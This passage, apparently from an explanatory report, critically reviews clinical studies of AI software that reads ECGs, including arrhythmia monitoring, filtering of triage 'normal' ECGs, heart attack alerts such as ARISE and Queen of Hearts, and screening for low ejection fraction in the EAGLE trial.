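Some false alarms would take much longer than 30 seconds, though. A physician may feel obliged to phone the patient at once about a report of ventricular tachycardia, and only 27% of the software's reports of it were correct, compared with 68% of the technicians'. The count also omits less serious rhythms, such as second-degree AV block, in which some beats fail to reach the ventricles. The software was wrong in 58% of its reports of that rhythm.

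How much work the software would save is less clear, because nobody timed the technicians. Johnson and colleagues expect lower labour costs but did not measure them.

In the accuracy comparison, the software outperformed technicians using an older program, not cardiologists. Nearly half of the arrhythmias the technicians missed were supraventricular tachycardias, which are usually less dangerous than ventricular tachycardia or a long pause. The gap was smaller for atrial fibrillation, with a sensitivity of 99.1% for the software and 90.5% for the technicians. The study could not detect an arrhythmia that both had missed, so both sensitivities are probably a little too high. Medicalgorithmics supplied the technology and the statistical analyses, employed several of the researchers and paid the lead researcher consulting fees, though none of its staff sat on the steering committee.

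Johnson and colleagues conclude that the software could safely replace the technicians. They note that it exceeds a benchmark from troponin testing, which requires a PPV of 70% and a negative predictive value (the share of cleared people who don't have the condition) of 99%. The technicians also exceed it, at 82.7% and 99.1%, while missing 44 arrhythmias per 1,000 patients, so the benchmark is a weak test of safety. Comparing how many arrhythmias the software and the technicians miss gives much better evidence.

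The study compared two readings of old recordings. No physician received the software's reports or treated a patient based on them. A physician who gets 2.4 times as many false alarms may start to dismiss alarms too quickly, and only a study of the software in use could detect that.

### Alerts from implanted recorders

Software already does some of this work in Scotland. An implanted loop recorder is a small device under the skin that monitors the heart for up to three years and sends an alert when it detects a possible arrhythmia. Many of these alerts are false. In May 2025 the Scottish health service switched on Medtronic's AccuRhythm, a neural network that hides alerts for atrial fibrillation and for pauses in the heartbeat if it classifies them as false.

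*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) compared the alerts from 445 patients before and after the switch. Staff saw 4,261 alerts before and 2,509 after, a fall of 41%. The network hid 1,007 alerts, which accounts for only part of the fall of 1,752.

The paper's estimate of 185 to 218 hours saved a year comes from multiplying the 1,007 hidden alerts by 11 to 13 minutes, the time staff took to review a transmission in earlier research. Nobody timed the Scottish staff. False alerts may take less time than real ones, which would make the estimate too high.

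The before-and-after comparison is also fragile. About 7% of patients produced more than 90% of alerts, so changing the settings on a few recorders could shift the total. The paper describes 12 months of monitoring on each side of the switch, but it appeared in April 2026, 11 months after the switch, so the second period can't have been complete. Alexander and colleagues did not study patient outcomes, so they can't say whether the network hid any important alerts.

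None of these studies reports a change in staffing. Four hours a week, the upper end of the Scottish estimate, could help a clinic see a few more patients but would not replace an employee.

### Triage ECGs that the software calls normal

In emergency departments, automated ECG interpretation has been proposed as a way to interrupt doctors less often. US guidelines call for a clinician to check the ECG of any adult with chest pain within 10 minutes of arrival, so staff carry each new tracing to a doctor who is usually busy with someone else. Villarroel, Houghton and colleagues (2021), in *A prospective analysis of time to screen protocol ECGs*, recorded 1,768 such trips in four months at one American hospital. The median trip took a technician 2.8 minutes, and the trips interrupted doctors 14.6 times a day.

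The software had called 45% of those ECGs "normal" or "otherwise normal" (normal apart from something minor, such as a slow heartbeat). If those ECGs could wait until a doctor saw the patient, the department would avoid about 6.6 interruptions and save 18 minutes of technicians' time a day. The saving would vary between hospitals. In an earlier study by Hughes and colleagues, quoted on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, the computer called only 26% of 855 triage ECGs normal.

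Two prospective studies of GE's rule-based program found that the wait was nearly always safe. Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG in Emergency Department Triage*, checked 2,275 ECGs that the program had called normal or otherwise normal. Cardiologists disagreed with 74 of the readings but found no STEMI, and no patient left hospital with a diagnosis of a heart attack or threatened heart attack. Zero cases in 2,275 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.6 per 1,000. The researchers did not follow patients after the visit, so they would have missed any heart attack diagnosed later.

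The second study did find dangerous cases. *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage* (Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues, 2024) covered 1,051 ECGs that the program had classified as normal at a Canadian hospital. Emergency doctors agreed with 97.8% of the readings and cardiologists with 98.7%. Three patients (0.29%) had a relevant change in care. Two went urgently to the catheter laboratory, and one went to the resuscitation area and had an angiogram the next day.

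Critics object to using a cardiologist's reading as the reference standard. The main example in McLaren, *Chest pain and computer 'normal' ECG. Wait for troponin?* (2025), is a 50-year-old with an hour of chest pain, a "normal" computer reading and a normal first troponin. An emergency doctor recognised the signs of a blocked artery, and the angiogram showed a 99% blockage. The cardiologist who later read the ECG without knowing the outcome reported only nonspecific changes. McLaren also cites a 68-year-old woman in the Canadian study whose final diagnosis was STEMI. The cardiologist had called her ECG normal, so the comparison with cardiologists counted the computer's reading as correct.

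McLaren and colleagues started from patients with proven heart attacks, reviewing emergency calls to the catheter-laboratory team at two urban hospitals from 2016 to 2022 (dates from Relias Media, *Computer Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion*). *Four patients with chest pain and 'normal' ECG* (McLaren, 2023) reports that, of 394 patients whose angiogram showed the artery responsible, 16 (4.1%) had a first ECG that the computer had called normal or otherwise normal. Emergency doctors recognised the heart attack from the ECG straight away in 6 of the 16. Those six reached the catheter laboratory in 80 minutes on average, compared with 238 minutes for the other ten. Some of that difference may exist because the doctors spotted the more obvious ECGs.

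These findings don't contradict the reassuring studies, since 4.1% is a share of heart attacks and 0.29% is a share of normal readings. Sixteen patients in seven years at two hospitals is about one per hospital per year. A department like the one Villarroel and colleagues studied would have about 2,400 "normal" readings a year, so even if a program missed 4% of these heart attacks, more than 99.9% of its "normal" readings would be correct.

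The same numbers give a rough estimate of the work of reviewing every ECG. At 2,400 normal readings a year each, the two hospitals would have had about 33,600 in seven years, and immediate review found six patients, or one per 5,600 ECGs. At 30 seconds per ECG, each patient found required about 47 hours of doctors' reading, about 260 hours of technicians' time and 5,600 interruptions. The true workload per patient is probably lower, because McLaren counted only patients whom the hospital treated as emergencies, and some people with a blocked artery are admitted as less urgent cases. In the Canadian study, care changed for one patient in 350, although at least one of the emergency referrals seems to have followed a positive troponin test rather than the ECG.

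If an immediate look finds one patient in 350 who may be losing heart muscle, it is clearly worthwhile, because finding each one takes doctors less than three hours of reading. At one in 5,600, the case is weaker and the harm from interruptions matters more. No study has measured that harm well enough to weigh it against the delay.

A better filter might avoid the choice. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* (2025) collected 42 patients with a blocked or nearly blocked artery and at least one ECG that an older program had called normal. A neural network flagged a heart attack on the first ECG in 34 of them (81%). Most cases came from a blog that collects instructive ECGs, and a case qualified only if the blog's editor had recognised the heart attack on the tracing. This probably makes the network look better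 than it would on ordinary misses. All 42 patients were ill, so the study can't show how many healthy people the network would flag, and therefore how many interruptions would remain. Three of the researchers hold shares in the company that makes the network.

One English hospital has already stopped requiring clinicians to review ECGs that the machine classifies as normal. Stanley, Sonksen and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of machine electrocardiogram interpretation and implementation of a de-prioritization protocol*, report that the average time from the ECG to arrival in the same-day care unit fell from 9.9 hours to 3.4. Skipping a 30-second reading seems unlikely to explain a saving of six and a half hours. The researchers compared only five days before the change with five days after it, and they did not count interruptions. They also warn that the hospital's new record system made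 some times unreliable.

Their accuracy figure is also generous. The machine called 153 of 302 ECGs normal, and they counted 144 of these readings (94%) as correct because at least one of two cardiologists agreed. Both cardiologists agreed with the machine on only 106 (69%).

### A saving of 99.5%

The largest claimed saving comes from a study in China of single-lead ECGs that people recorded themselves on portable devices. *Opportunistic Screening of Wolff-Parkinson-White Syndrome using Single-Lead AI-ECG Mobile System* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,566,626 recordings from 87,836 people. The syndrome, an extra electrical connection between the atria and ventricles that is present from birth, affects about 1 to 3 people in 1,000 and occasionally causes sudden death.

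The software flagged 16,457 recordings, and the researchers calculated the saving as 1 − 16,457 ÷ 3,566,626, or 99.5%. This assumes that cardiologists would otherwise have read all 3.6 million recordings, which nobody had proposed and which would take about 30,000 hours at half a minute each. The calculated saving also rises as the software flags fewer recordings, reaching 100% if it flags none.

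The key measure is how many cases the software leaves unread. Users requested a cardiologist's review of 48,104 recordings. Cardiologists confirmed the syndrome in 55 of these, and the software had flagged 25 of the 55, a sensitivity of 45.5%. Sensitivity across the whole collection was probably lower. To estimate it, the researchers had three cardiologists read 500 flagged recordings that nobody had sent for review, and 28 (5.6%) showed the syndrome. Applying that rate to all the flagged recordings gives about 922 true cases. Among reviewed recordings that the software had not flagged, 0.065% showed the syndrome, which scales up to about 2,308 missed cases. On these estimates, the software found 922 of 3,230 cases, or 29%.

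These figures are for recordings, not people. The average user made about 40, so if the software missed someone's first recording, it may have flagged a later one. The study doesn't report how many people the software found or missed, which is what a screening service most needs to know.

If cardiologists read every flagged recording, they would find one case per 18 readings, compared with one per 1,104 if they read every recording. They had already read 1,984 of the flagged recordings at users' request. Reading the other 14,473 would add 30% to the total they actually read and turn up about 810 more recordings that show the syndrome.

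## Testing alerts for heart attack

When a coronary artery closes, the heart muscle it supplies begins to die, and opening the artery sooner saves more muscle. An alert for this kind of heart attack is therefore worth having if it leads to faster treatment of the right patients, even if it saves staff no work.

### From first ECG to opened artery

If the doctor who checks a patient's first ECG sees a STEMI, they activate the catheter laboratory and call in a cardiologist and a team, who often come from home at night. The team finds the blockage with an angiogram and inflates a balloon inside the artery to open it. Door-to-balloon time runs from the patient's arrival to the balloon's inflation. The guideline target is to open the artery within 90 minutes of first medical contact, according to Digital Watch's *Emergency cardiology gets a lift from AI-read ECGs, with fewer false activations*.

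An ECG meets the STEMI criteria if the ST segment rises by at least 1 mm in two neighbouring leads. The threshold is higher in two of the leads on the front of the chest: 1.5 mm in women, 2 mm in men of 40 or over and 2.5 mm in younger men. A patient whose blood tests show a heart attack but whose ECG does not reach these thresholds has a non-ST-elevation heart attack (NSTEMI). Doctors usually stabilise such patients with drugs and do the angiogram later.

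Some patients whose ECG does not meet the STEMI criteria still have a blocked artery. *From STEMI to occlusion MI* cites pooled data on 40,777 people with an NSTEMI, a quarter of whom had a completely blocked artery when they had their angiogram. Their death rate was nearly double that of the patients whose artery was open. In *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, a Swedish study of 24,511 patients with chest pain, those with a blocked artery waited a median of 2.3 hours for an angiogram if their ECG met the STEMI criteria and 13 hours if it did not.

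The opposite error is a false activation, which puts the patient through an unnecessary invasive procedure and keeps the team from treating anyone else. Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025), in *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, cite reports that up to 40% of activations are false when emergency doctors or paramedics make the decision.

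A hospital can use software to prompt activations that the doctor had not considered, which will reduce missed blocked arteries but add some false activations. It can also use software to hold back activations that the doctor was about to make, which will reduce false activations but delay treatment for some people with a blocked artery. Results for one use are weak evidence about the other.

### ARISE: alerts on some dates and not others

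The main randomised trial of alerts is ARISE, from Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei. Chin-Sheng Lin, first author of the Lin et al. review, presented it in 2023, and the full results followed in 2024. According to MDedge's *AI-ECG gets STEMI patients to cath lab sooner*, the researchers randomised dates instead of patients. On AI dates, a neural network read each ECG and alerted the front-line doctor and the on-duty cardiologist if it suspected a STEMI. On the other dates, doctors worked as usual. The trial ran from May 2022 to April 2023 and covered 43,994 patients, but only 145 had a STEMI, 77 on AI dates and 68 on the others.

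The primary outcome was door-to-balloon time in emergency patients with a STEMI. The median was 82 minutes in the 67 patients on AI dates, 14 minutes shorter than the 96 minutes in the 65 patients on other dates. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, a review, also reports that the middle half of patients took 62.5 to 89.5 minutes with alerts and 78 to 137 minutes without. The slow end of that range was almost 48 minutes shorter with alerts, about three times the reduction at the fast end. Alerts probably help most when nobody has recognised the ECG promptly, and add little when a doctor has already acted on it.

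Lin and colleagues report a PPV of 89.5% for the alerts, compared with 12.9% for the hospital's Philips program, which would have raised nearly eight alarms for each correct one. They think the high PPV is why the cardiologists responded even late at night. They note that, across hospitals, staff override between 49% and 96% of computer alerts.

The same review also lists a PPV of 62.0% for ARISE, counting an alert as correct only if the patient had a STEMI with a totally blocked artery. The sensitivity (87.0%) and specificity (99.8%) are consistent with 108 alerts, 67 of them correct, and another 10 such patients missed. The American College of Cardiology's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction With Electrocardiogram* (2023) gives the PPV at the first presentation as 88.0%, which is consistent with 95 correct alerts out of 108. On that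 reading, about 28 alerts were for patients who counted as having a STEMI but did not have a totally blocked artery. A cardiologist would want to hear about most of those 28, so the 88.0% figure is a fair guide to how often an alert was worth someone's time.

Either way, 108 alerts over half the dates in a year is about four a week, which a cardiologist can live with.

The trial is weaker evidence that alerts improved patients' outcomes. Ejection fraction was 45.0% in the AI group and 47.5% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the typical hospital stay was five days in both. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography* reports fewer cardiac deaths with alerts (odds ratio 0.73, p = 0.029) and suggests that the narrower spread of treatment times contributed. This explanation is unlikely, because an odds ratio of 0.73 with that p-value requires about 200 deaths,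 more than the number of patients with a STEMI in the whole trial. Most of the deaths must have been among other patients, whom faster angioplasty could not have helped. Perhaps some of them benefited from a cardiologist's attention, or the difference arose by chance.

Only one hospital took part, and according to the same review, the researchers did not analyse the trial by intention to treat. The registry entry, as copied in MedPath's *Artificial Intelligence Based Rapid Identification of ST-elevation Myocardial Infarction Using Electrocardiogram*, excludes patients who had their ECG while the AI system was inactive. A hospital that bought the system would also have outages, so it would save slightly less time on average, but only frequent outages would eliminate a saving of 14 minutes.

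### Time savings in non-randomised studies

Two other Taiwanese teams compared door-to-balloon times with and without alerts but did not randomise. In one study, the median fell from 66 minutes in 86 patients without alerts to 53 minutes in 68 patients with them. In the other, *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Alarm Strategy Facilitates Management of Acute Myocardial Infarction*, it fell from 69 minutes in 57 patients before the system went live to 61 minutes in 32 patients afterwards.

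The second team also timed the step that an alert can speed up, from the ECG to the call for the catheter laboratory. The median time for this step fell from 6 minutes to 4. The alert therefore seems to account for only about 2 of the 8 minutes saved, though medians do not add up exactly. The rest probably came from other changes at the hospital between the two periods, or from staff working faster because they knew they were being timed. ARISE avoids much of this problem because its dates with and without AI fell in the same year.

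A hospital in Busan, South Korea, showed doctors the software's reading on alternate days throughout 2024 (*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*). Door-to-balloon time was 40.0 minutes on AI days and 47.3 on the others. Among the 1,524 patients, the software identified 96.7% of the STEMIs that an expert panel had confirmed, and the doctors alone identified 68.3%. The software's specificity was lower, at 75.9% against 84.5%, so for every 1,000 patients without a STEMI, it would flag 241 and the doctors 155. The extra 86 flags would not necessarily cause false activations, because a doctor still decides, but the Busan cardiologists would have far more reason than those in Taipei to start ignoring the alerts.

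Software can also read an ECG before the patient reaches hospital. In central Taiwan, an AI system returned readings to ambulance crews in 37 seconds on average, while online doctors serving other fire stations took 113 seconds (*Artificial intelligence-assisted remote detection of ST-elevation myocardial infarction*). The doctors' times varied greatly, so a few very late replies may account for much of the difference. The 76-second saving is small, and the larger gain would come from sending the ambulance straight to a hospital with a catheter laboratory.

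### Queen of Hearts and past activations

Queen of Hearts, from the company Powerful Medical in Bratislava, is designed to detect occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), a heart attack defined by a blocked or nearly blocked artery, whether or not the ECG meets the STEMI criteria. The network in ARISE was designed to detect STEMI. AiTiA MI had a broader task in ROMIAE and APACE, which was to detect or rule out any heart attack. The developers of Queen of Hearts trained it on more than 18,000 ECGs, using angiogram findings as the labels. Hospitals can use it through a smartphone app.

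*From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, a review, describes the developers' own test on 2,222 patients. The network detected 80.6% of the occlusions, ECG specialists 73.0% and the STEMI criteria 32.5%. Specificity was 93.7% for the network, 95.7% for the specialists and 97.7% for the criteria. Occlusions made up 21.6% of the cases, so for every 1,000 cases the network would find about 16 more occlusions than the specialists and raise about 16 more false alarms, a worthwhile but modest gain. The gain over the STEMI criteria is much larger, with about 104 more occlusions found and 31 more false alarms.

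*New study finds AI model improves heart attack detection* (UC Davis Health, 2025) describes a retrospective study of 1,032 patients at three US hospitals for whom doctors had activated the catheter laboratory between 2020 and 2024. Angiograms and blood tests confirmed that 601 of them had a heart attack that needed the laboratory, and the other 431 activations were false. On the first ECG, Queen of Hearts, an AI model, flagged 553 of the 601 (92%), while standard triage had recognised 427 (71%).

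The American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* gives the false-positive activation rate as 8% for the network and 42% for standard triage (more precisely, 7.9% and 41.8%). These are percentages of all 1,032 activations, including those for patients who had a STEMI. The network wrongly flagged 82 of the 431 patients without a STEMI, or 19%, so its specificity was only 81%.

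| Patients flagged on the first ECG | Queen of Hearts | Standard triage |
|---|---|---|
| With a confirmed heart attack (of 601) | 553 | 427 |
| Without one (of 431) | 82 | about 306 |
| False flags as a share of all 1,032 patients | 7.9% | 30% |
| False flags as a share of the 431 | 19% | 71% |
| False flags as a share of all flags | 13% | 42% |

The count of 306 is calculated from standard triage's reported specificity of 29%. A hospital that reports 42% of its activations as false is giving the share in the last row, so the comparable figure for the network is 13%, which is still a fall of more than two-thirds.

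In the table, standard triage flagged 71% of patients with a heart attack and 71% of those without, which is no better than guessing. Emergency doctors do much better with ordinary chest-pain patients, but this study included only patients who had worried a doctor enough to activate the laboratory. It therefore left out patients who were easy to rule out, as well as anyone whose blocked artery doctors had missed altogether. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* also points out that the gains are modelled, since no doctor saw the network's answer. Robert Herman, first author of the published study, is Powerful Medical's chief medical officer and a shareholder.

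Cooper and colleagues did a similar study at a Houston hospital and reported the potential harms more fully. Of the 304 activations they studied from 2022 and 2023, 118 (38.8%) were false. Powerful Medical ran the network on the ECGs without knowing the outcomes. The network gave a negative reading for 86 of the 118 false activations, but also for 20 of the 186 patients who did have an occlusion (a sensitivity of 89.2%). A hospital that cancelled activations when the reading was negative would have spared about four patients an unnecessary emergency procedure for each patient whose treatment it withheld or delayed.

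Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how long the 20 patients wait. Many hospitals might accept it if the team repeats the ECG and calls the laboratory 15 minutes later, but few would if the patients wait until the next day, as people with an NSTEMI often do. Cooper and colleagues do not recommend a veto and present the network as an aid that should not work alone.

A hospital could also avoid fewer false activations than the figure of 86 suggests. Cooper and colleagues judged only 76 of the 118 false activations avoidable, and the network identified 66 of those. Some of the other 42 involved patients whom a careful doctor would have sent anyway, such as people just resuscitated from a cardiac arrest. Some of the 118 patients also had serious artery disease. Eighteen had an artery opened with a stent or similar procedure, and 12 had bypass surgery.

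The network was best on ECGs known to mimic a heart attack. It rejected 15 of 17 false activations in patients with thickened heart muscle and all 7 in patients with left bundle branch block. It rejected only 9 of 16 in recently resuscitated patients. The study left out 71 activations because the hospital had no ECG on file, and it cannot show how many occlusions the emergency doctors missed.

### Queen of Hearts when nobody has raised the alarm

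The Swedish study avoids that gap because it included everyone who came to five emergency departments with chest pain and had a usable ECG. Of the 24,511 patients, 467 (1.9%) had an OMI. The network detected 243 of them, a sensitivity of 52%, compared with 23% for the STEMI criteria. The network's sensitivity was lower than the roughly 90% in the activation studies mostly because ambulance crews had taken the obvious cases straight to the catheter laboratory or coronary care unit, so the emergency departments saw the subtler ones.

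Lowering the threshold doesn't find many of the missed patients. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the network missed 224 occlusions and raised 237 false alarms. At 0.05, it would have found 57 more occlusions but raised 581 more false alarms, about ten for each extra occlusion. It would still have missed 167 patients, more than a third of those with an occlusion. Their ECGs probably showed no usable sign when recorded, so a second ECG or a blood test would help them more than a better network.

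It would have raised 480 alerts over 20 months in five departments, a manageable rate of about one a week in each. Of the 237 false alarms, 133 were for patients who were having a heart attack without a blocked artery, and most of those patients would have needed a cardiologist soon anyway.

The network could plausibly have sped up treatment, because only 21 of the 243 patients with an OMI whom it flagged had an angiogram within 90 minutes. The study did not test the doctors' own reading of the ECGs. Instead, a program applied the STEMI criteria using its automatic measurements. The doctors evidently used their judgement, since they did not treat most patients who falsely met the criteria as having a STEMI. Three of the researchers hold shares in Powerful Medical, though the company did not take part in deciding who had an OMI.

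A team in Bolzano, Italy, tested a smartphone AI-ECG app in 1,490 patients with suspected heart attacks but no ST elevation (Nani, Donazzan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography algorithm for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction*). The app flagged 108 patients, 91 of whom had an occlusion, and missed 27 others who did. Its sensitivity was therefore 77% (91 of 118) and its positive predictive value 84% (91 of 108). The paper and the European Society of Cardiology (2026) both describe the 84% as the share of occlusions that the app identified, but that share is 77%.

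The comparison with doctors is more misleading. The press release says that human ECG reading identified 42% of occlusions, against 84% for the app. Doctors sent 283 patients for an angiogram, and 118 (42%) had an occlusion. This figure is the PPV of the whole diagnostic pathway, including troponin tests, so it does not measure how well anyone read the ECG. By these counts, the pathway found all 118 occlusions and the app missed 27.

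The app's main advantage is speed, because it gives an answer from the first ECG, before the troponin result. It also raised only 17 false alarms, while the pathway led to 165 angiograms that found no occlusion, so a flag from the app is a much stronger reason to act at once. But 1,207 patients never had an angiogram because their troponin was normal or stable, so the study would have missed any occlusion among them. The results also come from only one hospital.

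### STEMI or occlusion

These studies matter most if doctors should rush patients with an OMI to the catheterization laboratory even when their ECG doesn't meet the STEMI criteria. Supporters of that view argue that the disease is named after one unreliable sign of it, and that the STEMI label often depends on how the patient was treated. *Door-to-Balloon Time Outperforms ST-Segment Elevation* found that opening an artery quickly predicted a final diagnosis of STEMI better than the ECG did. In the Swedish study, 43% of patients with an OMI were discharged with a diagnosis of STEMI and 44% with NSTEMI.

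A study that uses the final hospital diagnosis of STEMI as its reference standard is therefore partly measuring whether the software agrees with the doctors' decision to treat the patient urgently.

McLaren, Nunes de Alencar and colleagues (2025), who favour the OMI approach, say in *Reply* that its critics also regard the split between STEMI and NSTEMI as outdated. One critic, Dr Thomas, would rather grade coronary disease by how sudden and severe the blockage is than replace one two-way split with another.

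Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an OMI. Cardiologists grade flow through an artery from 0 (none) to 3 (normal). Cooper and colleagues accepted grades 0 to 2 with a raised troponin, or grade 3 if the troponin was very high. The Swedish team generally required grade 0 or 1 when they reviewed angiograms, but accepted a severe narrowing with a high troponin. An artery can also reopen by itself before the angiogram. The Swedish team note that a stricter definition raises the measured sensitivity and lowers the specificity, so accuracy figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

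The harder objection is that faster treatment may not help patients who have a blocked artery but no ST elevation. The case for emergency treatment rests largely on old trials of clot-dissolving drugs, in which patients with ST elevation benefited most. People with an NSTEMI and a blocked artery do die more often, but they may be sicker in other ways, so this doesn't prove that faster treatment would save them. *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, a 2026 review, says the key unanswered question is whether faster treatment helps these patients, and recommends that doctors use the OMI approach alongside the current pathway. Only a trial that treats some of these patients early and others at the usual time can answer that question.

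### DIFOCCULT-3

Emre Aslanger and colleagues in Turkey designed such a trial, DIFOCCULT-3, with 18 hospitals. *Time for a Diagnostic Paradigm Shift From STEMI/NSTEMI to OMI/NOMI*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, explains that they did not randomise individual patients because a cardiologist who can recognise an OMI could not ethically ignore one based on the patient's assigned group. Each hospital therefore formed two teams of cardiologists with similar experience, and the team on duty determined that day's approach.

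The emergency and referring doctors all had an AI app on their phones. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* identifies the app as Queen of Hearts. On OMI days, the app classified each ECG as OMI or not. On STEMI days, it gave an instruction to follow standard care.

On OMI days, doctors used the app but also looked for typical pain, unstable circulation, changes on repeated ECGs, poorly moving heart muscle on a bedside echocardiogram and a very high first troponin. The cardiologist on duty made the final decision. Any effect found in the trial therefore cannot be credited to the app alone.

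*The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (Aslanger and Aggul, 2026) reports early accuracy results for the 4,089 of the trial's 6,007 patients whose ECG did not meet the STEMI criteria. On STEMI days, doctors could still send these patients for an urgent angiogram under the guidelines' "high-risk NSTEMI" criteria, which identified 7.1% of the blocked arteries with a specificity of 96.4%. On OMI days, doctors identified 63.7% with a specificity of 79.9%, so they would send about one in five patients without a blocked artery for an urgent angiogram.

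The size of the gap makes it likely that actively looking for blocked arteries finds many more of them. The exact figures are less dependable, because some percentages do not match the counts beside them:

- Aslanger and Aggul give the 7.1% as 98 of 1,287 patients, which is 7.6%.
- They say that doctors reclassified 1,115 of 2,195 patients (46.2%) as needing urgent treatment, but 1,115 is 50.8% of 2,195.
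- If 1,115 is right, 304 of the 921 patients without a blocked artery had a false alarm, and the specificity was 67%, not 79.9%.

The count may be a misprint for 1,015, which is 46.2% of 2,195. That count would make the specificity 78% and the overall accuracy 70%, matching the published accuracy. No similar correction fixes the figures for the STEMI days, for which the printed counts give a specificity of about 92%.

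The proportion of patients with a blocked artery is also surprisingly high, at 58% on OMI days and 68% on STEMI days, even though these patients had no diagnostic ST elevation. Pooled studies of NSTEMI usually find 25% to 33%, according to *The Irreversible March of Time*. The Turkish team used a wider definition, which included some arteries with partial flow, but this may not explain the whole difference. The enrolment rules may have contributed, because a doctor's diagnosis of STEMI or OMI was enough to enter a patient in the trial, while anyone else needed a positive troponin. The two teams may therefore have enrolled slightly different kinds of patients.

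The trial's primary outcome is death or readmission to hospital for any reason within a year, which will matter far more than the accuracy figures. The investigators designed the trial to detect a 13% relative reduction in this outcome. Randomising patients individually would have required 3,185 patients, but patients treated by the same team tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The investigators assumed 50 patients per team and a correlation of 0.015 between their outcomes, so they multiplied 3,185 by 1 + 49 × 0.015, or 1.735. They rounded the result, 5,526, up to 6,000.

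The Syfrah (2024) copy of the registry entry listed 1 September 2026 as the expected end of follow-up. No one-year results on deaths or readmissions had appeared by early December 2026.

The trial's result for all patients will be easier to trust than the one for patients with an OMI but no STEMI, a second primary outcome, because the investigators identify that subgroup differently in the two arms. On OMI days, doctors identify these patients using repeated ECGs and bedside scans. On STEMI days, researchers mostly identify them afterwards by running the app on stored ECGs. The investigators concede in the protocol that nobody can apply a doctor's bedside judgement in retrospect. The two subgroups could therefore differ in how ill they were before treatment, and a difference in deaths between them might reflect that.

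### A trial of the app alone

A smaller trial in Lugano, Switzerland (NCT07077057), tests the effect of the software alone by randomising individual patients with suspected heart attacks who do not have a clear STEMI. For half of them, the doctor sees the PMcardio app's reading before deciding on treatment, and for the other half the doctor works as usual. The trial began in August 2025 and was still recruiting according to the Syfrah (2025) copy of its registry entry, last updated in May 2026. The investigators aim to enrol 500 patients and expect to finish collecting the main results in August 2027.

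The primary outcome is a "win ratio". The investigators compare every patient in one group with every patient in the other, first on death from heart disease within 30 days. If a pair ties, they compare whether a fully or almost fully blocked artery was treated within 120 minutes, then how long treatment took, then the peak troponin level, a rough measure of how much heart muscle died. The ratio is the number of pairs the AI group wins divided by the number it loses.

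With 500 patients there will probably be few deaths, so treatment times and troponin will decide most of the pairs of patients that are not ties. The trial can show whether the app gets blocked arteries open sooner and limits heart damage, but it is too small to show whether fewer patients die. Doctors will see the app's readings for only some patients, but may learn from them to recognise subtle occlusions unaided, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

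## Testing screening for heart disease not yet diagnosed

Screening software looks for undiagnosed heart disease in people who had an ECG for another reason, such as a check before an operation. Alerts for chest pain, by contrast, can only speed up treatment for patients who have already asked for help. Most screening trials concern low ejection fraction, which often causes no symptoms at first and which doctors can treat with inexpensive drugs. In these trials, the software flags an ECG, a doctor decides whether to order an echocardiogram, and the researchers count the new diagnoses.

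### Whom the trials randomise and what they count

Doctors who get alerts for only some of their patients may learn from the alerts and order more echocardiograms for the rest. That would shrink the measured effect, as it might in the Lugano trial. Many researchers therefore randomise whole teams, doctors or practices. Researchers may also do this for administrative reasons. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, the protocol of a British trial, chose to randomise practices because the National Health Service (NHS) standardises its clinical, financial and data rules at that level.

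Ideally, trials would measure whether screening improves patients' health, but that takes an enormous trial. In EAGLE, the largest trial for low ejection fraction, alerts for 11,573 patients led to about 30 extra diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 40% or less. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) assumes from earlier research that 9.8% of people with this condition develop heart failure each year without treatment and 6.5% with it. At those rates, five years of treatment would prevent heart failure in about 12 of every 100 people, or three or four of EAGLE's 30. A trial of EAGLE's size could not detect that difference. New diagnoses are easier to measure because they are more common, appear within weeks and are already in the hospital's records.

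The drawback of counting diagnoses is that almost any extra testing produces more of them. A reader commenting on StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) notes that a doctor who diagnosed by rolling a die would also raise the count. Requiring an echocardiogram rules out such false diagnoses, but the count still includes mild cases that might never have caused trouble. EAGLE also counted only diagnoses made within 90 days, so a patient in the comparison group who was diagnosed on day 100 counted as undiagnosed.

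### EAGLE

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports on EAGLE, a trial that randomised 120 US primary care teams at 45 clinics or hospitals. The Mayo Clinic's network read the routine ECGs of 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure. If it flagged a patient, clinicians in the alert group received an email suggesting an echocardiogram. The other clinicians did not see the network's results.

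Doctors newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients in the alert group and 1.6% in the comparison group, or one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the data are consistent with anywhere from about 120 to 670 patients per extra diagnosis.

The network flagged 6% of patients in both groups. Scaled to 1,000 patients, the results look like this:

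| Per 1,000 patients | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the network | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 23 | 30 |
| New diagnoses among flagged patients | 9 | 12 |
| New diagnoses among other patients | 7 | 9 |
| All echocardiograms | 182 | 192 |
| All new diagnoses | 16 | 21 |

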